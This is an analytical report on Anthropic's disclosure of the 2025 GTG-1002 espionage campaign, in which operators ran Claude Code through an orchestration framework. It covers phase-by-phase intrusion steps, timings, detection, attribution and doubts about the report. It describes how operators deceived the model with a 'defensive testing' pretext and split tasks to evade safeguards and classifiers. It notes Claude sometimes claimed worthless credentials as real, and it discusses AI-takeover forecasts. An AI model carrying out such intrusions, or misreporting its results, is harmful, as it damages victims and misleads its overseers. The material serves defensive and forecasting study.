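# AI-orchestrated espionage campaigns reported in 2025, measured against state hacking units

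## What was reported in 2025, and why state units are the yardstick

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, disclosed that a hacking group had used one of its products to run an espionage campaign with little human labour. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the activity in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion rather than choosing targets and deciding what to risk.

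In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a forerunner to the campaign, a large-scale extortion operation that also used Claude Code but in which people still directed the work closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The trade news site CyberScoop reported that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), people in these later cases were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. GTG-1002 remains the best-documented case from 2025. In reporting it, Anthropic claimed that attackers can now use AI "to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". Testing that claim requires knowing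 what the software does, what such teams do, and what would count as a match.

### The tool and the framework around it

A language model by itself only produces text. An agentic coding tool runs the model in a loop in which the model writes a command, the tool runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. Programmers use these tools for ordinary work. Given one instruction to fix a program, the model may run the failing test, read the error message, open the file it points to, change a line and run the test again. If the available commands include a network scanner and a password cracker, the same loop can probe somebody else's network.

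Claude Code is Anthropic's tool of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed AI agents, reports that by default Claude Code can only read files and asks the user before it edits anything or runs a command. With automatic approval switched on, it plans and takes many steps without asking. These permissions protect users from the tool's mistakes, but they don't protect the owner of a target network, because the attacker is the user and sets the permissions. Claude Code reaches other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, and the GTG-1002 operators built their system around it.

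A campaign against thirty organisations also needs an orchestration framework, the software around a model that splits a campaign into tasks, hands them to model instances (separate running copies of the model) and keeps the shared record. Anthropic reports that in GTG-1002's framework, Claude broke each attack into tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and other instances of Claude carried them out. The surrounding software tracked each attack's progress and gathered the results across sessions. Splitting the work also disguised it, because each task looked legitimate in isolation and the instance that received it lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose.

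### The phases of an intrusion

Break-ins for espionage follow a fairly regular order, whether people or software carry them out. In an invented example, a government wants a chemical manufacturer's process for making a new catalyst.

First, an official decides that this company is worth the diplomatic trouble if the theft comes to light. The attackers then begin reconnaissance, the search for a way in. They list the company's internet-facing machines and find an old portal where suppliers upload invoices. Exploitation turns a weakness into access. Here, a flaw in the portal lets the attackers run their own commands on it, which gives them control of one machine. They move on to credential theft, the search for passwords and keys, and find a maintenance account's password in a settings file on the portal. Lateral movement is going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network.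 The maintenance password also opens the server where the research department keeps its files. Collection means finding the forty documents that describe the catalyst among several hundred thousand. The last step is exfiltration, copying the stolen data out of the victim's network, perhaps in small portions at night so that the traffic does not stand out.

Everything after the choice of target counts as tactical work, but some of the steps between phases are natural decision gates, where the operation waits for a person to approve the next phase. Attacking the portal takes the operation from looking to breaking in, and using the maintenance password may set off an alarm. Anthropic places the human approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign at similar points. Its account divides the campaign slightly differently, into six phases. The invented case leaves out the last of these, in which Claude wrote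 up each attack so that other operators could resume it.

### State units as a measure

A state unit is a military, intelligence or contracted team that breaks into networks for a government. In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, RAND (2024) ranked attackers on a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, defined by the people, time, money and skill behind an operation. State units occupy the top two steps. In the version of the scale in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a standard state operation (OC4) has about a hundred people and up to $10 million, while a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states (OC5) has about a thousand people and up to $1 billion. RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a good deal, because attackers' funding, expertise, infrastructure and existing access can vary independently.

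Forecasters measure dangerous AI capability against state hacking units because those units have a record of real-world results, whereas a score on a set of hacking puzzles has no obvious meaning outside the test. RAND's examples of severe breaches at places that had invested heavily in security include the Iranian nuclear programme and Google. Skilled labour has also been scarce, and Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, counts the difficulty of assembling expert-level capacity among the reasons cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. If AI can supply that capacity, it makes sense to measure it as a number of people.

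Some scenarios of AI takeover depend on the same measure. Dean wrote his forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress with one branch in which AI systems take control from humans. He defines an AI as having a hacking horizon of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that a top professional team of five would need time T to complete. In January 2025 he asked about ten participants at a security forecasting session how long that horizon would have to be before an AI could take over its own servers in a data centre secured against OC4 attackers, where the defences would stop an ordinary state operation. The pooled answer was 271 days, which Dean treats as roughly a year, though with so few respondents it is only an informed guess.

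State units are still an imperfect yardstick. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Comparing an AI campaign with the public record therefore means comparing it with operations that were caught, which probably underrates the best units. The technical gap between state units and other attackers may also be closing. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published by Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication or breadth of technique is a good guide to the risk an attacker poses. If that is right, matching a state unit's technique proves less than it used to, and a fair comparison must also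 consider the unit's staff, patience, infrastructure and choice of targets.

### What a calibration point requires

A calibration point is a dated real event, with a known AI system, task and result, used to place the AI on a scale of human capability. It also needs a known human equivalent, meaning the number of people, their skill level and the time they would have needed to get the same result. The GTG-1002 disclosure has a date and, if Anthropic's account is sound, describes a real event. It only partly specifies the system, task and result, and it gives no human equivalent.

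Anthropic names Claude Code and outlines the framework, but it does not say which version of Claude did the work, and it has not published the framework's code or the operators' prompts. Not knowing the version makes forecasting harder, because successive versions differ greatly in ability and an analyst plotting capability over time needs to know which one was used.

The espionage targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic doesn't name the victims and says almost nothing about how well they defended themselves. Its description would fit a break-in through a large company's neglected server as well as one through its best-guarded server, but only the second would be impressive by a state unit's standards.

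"A handful" out of "roughly 30" could mean a success rate of one in ten or one in five. Anthropic gives examples of the kinds of data the attackers extracted but no full list, so outsiders can't judge how valuable the intelligence was to the people who ordered it.

Anthropic says that the work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time" but gives no headcount or number of hours. The full report includes timings for two sample sequences, in one of which Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. These timings do not show how long a skilled person would have taken to do Claude's share.

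Laboratory tests have the opposite gap, because the human time is known precisely but the task is artificial. Cybench, a benchmark Dean relies on, consists of 40 puzzles from four professional hacking competitions, each with a record of the fastest human team's time, from 2 minutes to 25 hours. The organisers, however, made sure that every puzzle has a solution. Dean corrects for this by assuming that a team facing a real target would have to try about five equally long approaches before one worked, so a perfect score on 25-hour puzzles corresponds to a horizon of only 5 hours on real hacking tasks. The early part of his forecast's timeline depends heavily on that factor of five. A real campaign with known human hours could test it, but GTG-1002 does not provide those hours.

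### Labour saved, reach extended, unit replaced

Discussion of the 2025 disclosure often conflates three questions: whether AI saved a unit labour, whether it let the unit do more, and whether it could replace the unit. If AI took over four-fifths of the work on each target, a ten-person unit that handles three targets a month could release eight people and still handle three, which would save labour. It could also keep all ten people and handle fifteen targets, which would extend what it does. Replacement would mean that operations continued at the same standard without any of the ten people. The four-fifths figure doesn't show that this is possible, because the remaining fifth may be work that the software cannot do.

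Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort, which makes a large saving of labour plausible. Evidence of that saving would ideally include the hours the same people spent on similar operations before they had the AI, but Anthropic describes no earlier operation by GTG-1002 for comparison. Some of the saved time also went into checking whether what Claude claimed to have found or obtained was real.

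The evidence that AI let the unit do more is somewhat better. Anthropic describes simultaneous intrusions and, at the peak, several requests per second, faster than any human operator could sustain. This suggests that AI helped the unit attack thirty organisations at once with familiar methods. There is little sign that it let the unit enter networks it could not otherwise have entered, because the toolkit consisted overwhelmingly of open-source software for security testing. In the US House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), committee members wrote about what "a capable and well-resourced nation-state cyber actor" could now accomplish with commercial AI, and the committee's headline called the operation "partially autonomous".

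The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI can replace a state hacking unit. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets, built the framework, persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate defensive testing, and approved the riskiest moves. Anthropic also found signs that they passed continuing access on to other teams. It infers that less experienced and less resourced groups can now "potentially" mount attacks of this size, and if they did, software would be doing the work of a unit they never had. GTG-1002 is not an example of this, because Anthropic describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. But a takeover scenario such as Dean's depends on whether AI can replace a unit. An AI acting against its own developer could not count on staff to pick its targets, check its findings or rebuild its framework when something broke, so a campaign in which a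 staffed unit used AI to save labour or widen its reach is only indirect evidence of what such an AI could do.

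## The September 2025 campaign, phase by phase

Anthropic has described the GTG-1002 campaign several times, and the accounts differ in detail. The fullest is its November 2025 technical report. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, added to it in written testimony to Congress that December. The House committee released his statement in the same file as Hansen's *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), the statement of a Google executive. Graham's spoken answers are in the hearing transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). These accounts all rest on what Anthropic could see, which was the use of Claude, so they largely leave out whatever the operators did by hand or with other software.

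### The framework

According to Guru and colleagues, the operators ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with security-testing tools. Some instances of Claude worked as orchestrators, which divided up the attacks, and others as sub-agents, which carried out the parts. The framework based each request on the result of the previous one. If a scan found a login page, for example, the next task might be to work out how that page verified users' identities.

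Claude accessed its tools through Model Context Protocol servers. According to Anthropic, one server let it run commands on remote machines dedicated to penetration testing, which means breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. Another operated a web browser. Others analysed code, ran systematic tests for vulnerabilities, and listened for callbacks, the signals a target sends back when an exploit has worked. The operators mainly wrote code to connect these tools and developed little or no new hacking software.

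The operators also spread the work over many Claude accounts. According to Graham's written statement, separate instances on these accounts each handled parts of the attacks on different targets, and the traffic passed through a concealed network that the operators controlled. This divided the work, but it also meant that nobody could see the whole operation from any single account.

A new session with a language model begins without knowledge of earlier ones, so an operation lasting several days needs notes stored outside the model. GTG-1002's framework kept such a record and used it to decide when to move each attack to the next phase. Claude wrote much of the record, in structured text files. When an operation resumed after a break of days, nobody had to reconstruct its progress by hand.

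### Choosing targets and looking for a way in

People did nearly everything in the first phase. They chose the organisations, entered a target into the framework, and presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing so that it would take part. In its public summary, Anthropic also places the building of the framework in this phase, after the choice of targets. The phase had no separate approval point, because entering the target was the order to begin.

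In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude worked almost without guidance. It examined several targets in parallel, keeping a separate working context for each so that findings about different organisations did not mix. It catalogued the systems each target exposed, studied how they authenticated users and noted possible weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Claude listed hundreds of services and endpoints (the addresses at which programs accept requests).

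In one of the few successful intrusions, Claude mapped the victim's internal network across several address ranges and picked out the systems most worth attacking, including databases and the platforms that schedule and run the organisation's automated jobs. Anthropic classes this as reconnaissance, but mapping an internal network normally requires some access to it already. The six phases are therefore better read as kinds of work than as a strict sequence, with Claude returning to reconnaissance each time it reached somewhere new.

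What came out of the phase was a summary for the operators. They read it and decided whether to go on to exploitation.

### Breaking in

Anthropic gives one example of the third phase, in which Claude found and tested vulnerabilities. Claude scanned the target, listed its services, and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests, including to internal systems the outsider can't reach directly. Claude then researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote code tailored to it, confirmed through callbacks that the exploit would work, and wrote a report with recommendations.

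A person then reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation. Claude used the exploit to gain a foothold on the victim's systems, where it listed internal services, looked for their admin pages, and found the internal addresses where machines look up their own configuration.

The operator's approval came fairly late in this sequence. A callback arrives only if the victim's server has reacted to a hostile request, so Claude had already confirmed the flaw on the live system before the operator saw the report and approved using it. A cautious unit might want a person involved earlier, since such a test can alert the defenders.

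Graham told Congress that most of the infiltration attempts failed. Neither he nor the November report explains at what stage they failed. Claude may have found no usable weakness, or found one that did not work in practice, or an operator may have reviewed the findings and decided not to continue. These possibilities would reflect very differently on the AI, but the published account does not give enough detail to tell them apart.

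### Moving through the victim's network

In the fourth phase Claude collected credentials and used them to move from system to system. Once the operators authorised it, Claude queried internal services, extracted authentication certificates from configuration files and tried the credentials on other machines. It worked out which credentials opened which services and how much access each credential gave. It then used that information to reach databases, internal programming interfaces, logging systems and container registries, which store packaged software ready to run. In the process it mapped the internal network and the access rights within it.

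It is less clear how closely people controlled this phase. Anthropic says in the overview of its report that people had to authorise the use of harvested credentials for lateral movement. In the section on this phase, it says people reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", while Claude tested logins across the network by itself. Both accounts could be true if an operator gave general approval for each victim and Claude needed further approval only for the most sensitive systems. One approval could then have covered many individual logins.

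### Taking the data

Anthropic says Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to query databases, extract data, identify proprietary information and sort the results by intelligence value. From other victims it took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. The sorting matters as much as the copying because, in the invented case of the chemical manufacturer, analysts who know the subject and the language would ordinarily have to find the forty useful documents. Anthropic observed that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, and takes this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen material and not just writing explanations for its users.

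In the worked example for this phase, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure, and copied out account details and password hashes, the scrambled forms in which systems store passwords. It identified the accounts with the highest privileges and created a backdoor account for getting in again later. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. An operator reviewed the summary and approved the final targets for exfiltration.

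In this example, the human approval again comes after some consequential steps. Claude had already created the backdoor, though a vigilant administrator might notice the unexpected new account, and had downloaded the complete results "to local system". Anthropic does not say whose system this was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network and the operator was only choosing what to keep. That would fit Anthropic's description, elsewhere in the report, of the last human decision as covering the scope and retention of the exfiltrated data. If it was a machine inside the victim's network, the operator still controlled whether any data left.

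Operators also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials or secrets that proved worthless.

### Records and handover

Anthropic calls the sixth phase documentation and handoff, although Claude produced the documentation throughout the campaign. Its files listed the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, the techniques it had used and the progress of each attack. No one had to approve any of this. The files let another operator resume the work and helped the people in charge decide what to do next. In a unit without such software, skilled operators have to find time for this clerical work, and the records are worse when they don't.

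Anthropic says the apparent handover of access to other teams was for sustained operations, after the initial intrusions had met their intelligence objectives. It does not describe its evidence or say who these teams were, how many people they had or whether they used AI. If Anthropic is right about the handover, GTG-1002 carried out the first part of a longer espionage effort, and Anthropic's account covers the part that ran through Claude.

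### Timings, tempo and tools

Anthropic gives working times for the two sequences it describes in detail.

| Sequence | Claude's work | Claude's time | Operator's work | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Finds a flaw, writes and tests an exploit, breaks in, explores | 1 to 4 hours | Reviews findings, approves exploitation | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Database extraction | Logs in, copies and sorts data, creates a backdoor account, writes a summary | 2 to 6 hours | Reviews findings, approves final exfiltration targets | 5 to 20 minutes |

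Together, the two sequences would take 3 to 10 hours of Claude's time and 7 to 30 minutes of a person's. Even at 30 minutes each, one operator could finish the reviews for ten victims in about five hours. This is a best case, because the sum leaves out the credential phase and both examples describe attacks that worked. Anthropic does not say how many runs the ranges are based on, or whether Claude's hours include time spent waiting for an answer.

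Humans also made few decisions, perhaps four to six critical ones per hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's public summary. "Campaign" here seems to mean the operation against a single target. Four of the decisions would be choosing the target, approving exploitation, authorising the use of credentials and settling what to exfiltrate. The others could come from requests to enter sensitive systems.

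A month after the November report, which gave no headcount, Graham made a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. He did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at the figure, how skilled the ten people would have to be, or how long they would have needed, so the estimate cannot be converted into hours of work.

At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected this the day after publication. At two requests per second, 5,000 requests would take about 42 minutes, so the published figures are compatible with a peak of less than an hour. Anthropic does not say how long the peak lasted or how many requests Claude made during the whole campaign. The requests may also have come from many instances working on different targets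 at once, in which case each intrusion could have moved more slowly.

According to Graham's written statement, the human operators followed the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. He mentions this as evidence of who they were, but it also suggests that they gave approvals during working hours and that an operation needing approval in the evening may have waited until morning.

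The toolkit was mostly open source and included network scanners, password crackers, frameworks for attacking databases and suites for analysing compiled programs. Claude also wrote custom exploit code, as in the request forgery example, but Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic does not say whether the flaws Claude exploited were already public.

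A later comparison supports the view that the operation's technique was ordinary. Guru and colleagues mapped 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad tactics. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the tactics. The median actor used 16 techniques, but dozens of actors rated as medium risk had a profile similar to GTG-1002's, and several rated as low risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which the analysts attribute to its use of an AI agent to chain the techniques together. The scoring method is Anthropic's own, and one of its three components is the model's contribution to the harm, so a campaign run largely by Claude was bound to score highly. The technique count is more independent than the risk score, and it shows that GTG-1002 covered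 most stages of an attack without using an unusual number of methods.

### Detection and account bans

Graham says Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity that it could confirm. The company runs several automated systems that look for suspicious use, including classifiers, which are models trained to recognise hacking requests, and rules that match known patterns. One of these systems raised an alarm, and human investigators took over at once. According to the November report, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

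At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. According to the transcript published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham answered that the operators had concealed their network, which made the activity hard to trace, had split the attack into parts that looked harmless separately, and had deceived the model. The first two came from the framework and the infrastructure around it, so the design that let the operators work on many targets at once also delayed their detection.

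The investigation then lasted ten days. Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it judged appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. It used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Graham adds that the company passed technical indicators to partners, including other AI developers. No more than about three and a half weeks passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of the investigation. Because Anthropic banned accounts one after another, some may have stayed active for part of the ten days.

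The bans cut the operators off from those accounts but could not remove a backdoor from a victim's network or cancel a stolen password. Any access already passed to another team would have lasted until the victim found it, and Anthropic has not reported whether the victims found any such access.

### What Anthropic did not disclose

Several facts that a comparison with a state unit would need are missing from the published accounts.

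- Anthropic does not give the number of operators. Its report speaks of operators in the plural and of handoffs between them, so there was more than one. Graham's single operator managing ten people belongs to his estimate of equivalent labour and is not a count of GTG-1002's staff.
- It does not name the victims. The November report mentions major technology corporations and government agencies among the confirmed successes. Guru and colleagues later referred to government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, which widens the description without identifying anyone.
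- The time and labour spent on building the framework are unknown. This may be the most awkward gap, since a few minutes of supervision per attack could rest on weeks or months of programming. The cost has probably fallen since. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the same structure for anyone who downloads them.
- There is no exact count of successful intrusions, and Anthropic does not define success. A foothold on one server and the theft of a whole database might each count as one.
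- No account identifies the model version. For the cases it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, Anthropic at least names the families of Claude models involved, but it has not done so for GTG-1002.
- The operators' spending is missing too, both on Claude and on the network that hid them.

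## How far the report can be trusted

Anthropic's disclosure makes four claims that need separate evidence: that the intrusions took place, that a Chinese state-sponsored group carried them out, that Claude did most of the work, and that the case was the first of its kind to be documented. There is good evidence that the intrusions took place, weaker evidence for the attribution to China and for Claude's share of the work, and poor evidence that the case was the first.

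### Whether the intrusions took place

Claude needed the output of each command to choose the next, so wherever it was doing the work, Anthropic could see what the targets' machines sent back as well as what the operators asked for. This included a list of accounts from a victim's database. Graham repeated the company's account to Congress, where a knowingly false statement is a crime. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but it makes it very likely that somebody used Claude to attack real organisations and got into some of them.

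The number of successes is less certain. Anthropic wrote that its investigation "validated a handful of successful intrusions" but did not say how. That count is probably a minimum. If Anthropic relied on Claude's sessions alone, it would have missed any break-in that the operators finished by hand. If it counted only intrusions that victims confirmed, it would have missed any that victims never noticed.

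Some coverage reported the roughly thirty targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", but the group tried to enter about thirty and mostly failed. The mistake turns a success rate of perhaps 10 to 20 percent into one of 100 percent. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* refers to "approximately 30 US targets", although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* told German readers that the attack was ultimately prevented, which overlooks the intrusions that succeeded.

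### Who was behind them

The full report originally stated as fact, without giving reasons, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had conducted the operation. The public summary called this an assessment made "with high confidence". A changelog entry of 17 November 2025, four days after publication, records a change to the full report's attribution. Anthropic's wording has continued to vary. On his witness form for the December hearing, Graham (2025) called the campaign "CCP-sponsored" (Chinese Communist Party). In September 2026, Anthropic wrote only of a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

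Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the missing reasons. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what Anthropic would expect China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, to want. Like Graham after him, he cited the operators' office hours and holidays, and he added that they did not work weekends. Klein also said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

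The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest of this evidence, because other investigators can check whether a server was reused, but Anthropic has not published the details. The targets are weaker evidence, since several countries' intelligence services would be interested in technology companies and foreign governments. Activity during Chinese office hours suggests salaried staff, but Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia share China's time zone, and a careful group could imitate a Chinese timetable.

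Even evidence that the operators were in China would not prove that they worked for the state. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic later identified two members of a Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group had found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the vendor) in a major security product. Anthropic now warns investigators that technical sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

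Some observers found it odd that a Chinese state unit would use Claude. Tiffany Saade, a researcher on Cisco's AI defence team, told CyberScoop that such a group would more likely build something in-house, where an American company could not watch it. She suggested that the operators may have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work and the operators accepted the risk or expected to stay hidden. GTG-1002 would not have been the only Chinese group to make that choice, though the evidence for this also comes from Anthropic. The company said in August that Chinese hackers had used its AI to target telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story.

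China denied the accusation the day after the disclosure. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a Bloomberg reporter asked about the campaign, wrongly describing it as an attack on Anthropic itself. Lin replied that he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking. China would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true, so the denial is little evidence either way. But Lin was right that Anthropic had published no evidence for the attribution.

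The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) also named a Chinese state-sponsored group in its letter asking Anthropic to testify, but this adds little evidence because the letter cited Anthropic's report as the source. The public case for Chinese state involvement is therefore moderate. Klein's reasons are of the right kind and support the same conclusion, but outsiders cannot verify them.

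### Whether Claude did most of the work

Anthropic watched Claude's side of the campaign directly, so its statement that Claude did a great deal of the work is credible. Its figure of 80 to 90 percent is less certain, because it also depends on how much work the humans did, and Anthropic had to estimate that without seeing most of it. Some critics also argue that the figure overstates Claude's independence, even if it measures effort accurately.

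The corrected request rate also affects this claim, because Anthropic treats the operation's speed as proof that a model was acting autonomously. The first version of Anthropic's summary overstated the rate by a factor of several hundred or more. The argument still holds at the corrected rate, but conventional software can also send several requests per second, so speed alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script. The error also made the AI look more formidable, and it appeared in the version written for general readers.

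### Whether it was the first case

Anthropic said it believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It claimed more firmly that no one had previously documented an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection. Both claims cover only documented cases, and an outsider would struggle to find a counterexample and cannot prove that none exists.

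Reports of AI-assisted hacking by Chinese groups had appeared before. The technology news site The Stack pointed to an 8 October 2025 report by the security company Volexity, which had "a high degree of confidence" that a group it called UTA0388 used language models in its operations. Volexity inferred this partly from the pace of the campaigns and from nonsensical decisions that a person would be unlikely to make. The same month, OpenAI reported malicious uses of its models, including attempts to write basic malware. In these cases the models assisted the attackers, whereas Anthropic described a model carrying out the intrusion itself, so its narrower claim may well be correct.

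However, another attacker may have been doing similar things at the same time. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) described a server whose operator used Claude Code to support mass exploitation, with more than 900 confirmed successes. The server had been active since at least September 2025, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, but that does not show when the operator began using Claude Code. For a forecaster, when attackers became able to work this way matters more than who published first. September 2025 is best read as the latest date for that, since earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

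### The missing indicators

Security researchers complained most about what Anthropic had left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses or file fingerprints, that help defenders recognise an intrusion. He also objected that the techniques it described were off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" because so little of it was verifiable. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them. By contrast, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed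 indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. This partly answers the objection, because some outsiders can check the account, but the public benefits only if one of them publishes its findings. Anthropic has since supplied one of the items that djnn listed as missing, a mapping by Guru and colleagues of the campaign's techniques onto the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Its September 2026 report also includes indicators for several newer cases, and Martin compares this favourably with OpenAI's reporting.

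Publishing the GTG-1002 indicators would help verify some of the four claims more than others. A victim could search its logs for the addresses and confirm a break-in, and researchers could test the claimed overlap with known Chinese infrastructure. Both would learn much less about how much of the work Claude did, because a command usually looks the same in a victim's logs whether a person or a model chose it.

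### Commercial and political motives

Daniel Card, a British security professional, dismissed the disclosure as marketing. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025) made a similar point less harshly, saying that apocalyptic stories are good advertising for AI. A report that an AI product can do the work of ten hackers makes the product sound capable.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When the American senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the campaign, LeCun told him that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had invested heavily in openly released models. The campaign embarrassed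 Anthropic because it ran on the company's own closed model, but it also illustrated one advantage of closed models. Anthropic could detect the operators and ban them, which the developer of a model that anyone can download usually cannot do. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reported at the time that Anthropic had not replied to LeCun.

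Anthropic also had a stake in American policy towards China. Two months before the disclosure, it had tightened its terms of service to make its products harder to use from places where it does not sell them. Less than three weeks after the disclosure, its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). A case of Chinese spies misusing an American model would be useful to a company taking part in that policy debate.

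Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had also overstated a model's abilities earlier. In 2024, according to The Stack, he wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan then pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton said he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

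These motives give more reason to doubt the report's emphasis than to doubt that the intrusions happened. Anthropic gained from stressing autonomy, novelty and a foreign adversary, so its general claims on these points deserve some skepticism. Inventing the intrusions would have been much riskier, because the authorities and the companies that received its data could have contradicted it. Cynicism could also leave outsiders knowing even less. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned in response to the September 2026 report that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone gives them an incentive or requires them to.

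### What developers see, catch and choose to publish

Anthropic sees only campaigns that run on its own models, so even if the report is accurate, GTG-1002 is not a random sample of what state units do with AI. Anthropic would not see a unit that ran an open model on its own machines, and the units with the most to hide have the strongest reason to work that way. The published cases are therefore likely to understate what the best units can do with AI. Within a single campaign, Anthropic sees what Claude does but little of what people do without it, so its estimate of AI's share of the work may be too high.

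Developers can report only the campaigns they catch. Careful operators who work slowly and keep each account's activity small have a better chance of escaping, so the known cases are a poor guide to the best units. The AI-assisted operations that developers catch are also probably more automated than average, so estimates of autonomy may be too high. A highly automated attack produces many requests and runs for a long time, while a hacker who asks for help with an occasional script looks much like any other programmer.

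The developer also chooses which cases to describe. In September 2026 Anthropic said its cases were "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had identified, not typical misuse. Martin notes that the company gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so readers cannot tell how many unimpressive operations there were for each impressive one. Anyone who treats the published cases as typical will overestimate what attackers usually achieve with AI, and how reliably. The selection matters less for estimating the most that attackers have achieved, although the true limit may be higher because developers never see some campaigns.

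GTG-1002 is best treated as a lower bound on what a well-resourced group could do with AI in September 2025. It is weak evidence about the average operation that uses AI.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The best outside check on Anthropic's threat reporting concerns a different campaign. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) described an operation it calls CaptiveCrunch, in which hackers took control of traffic on guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues and sent travellers to fake login pages or malware. Microsoft attributed the operation to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. It said the hackers used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations.

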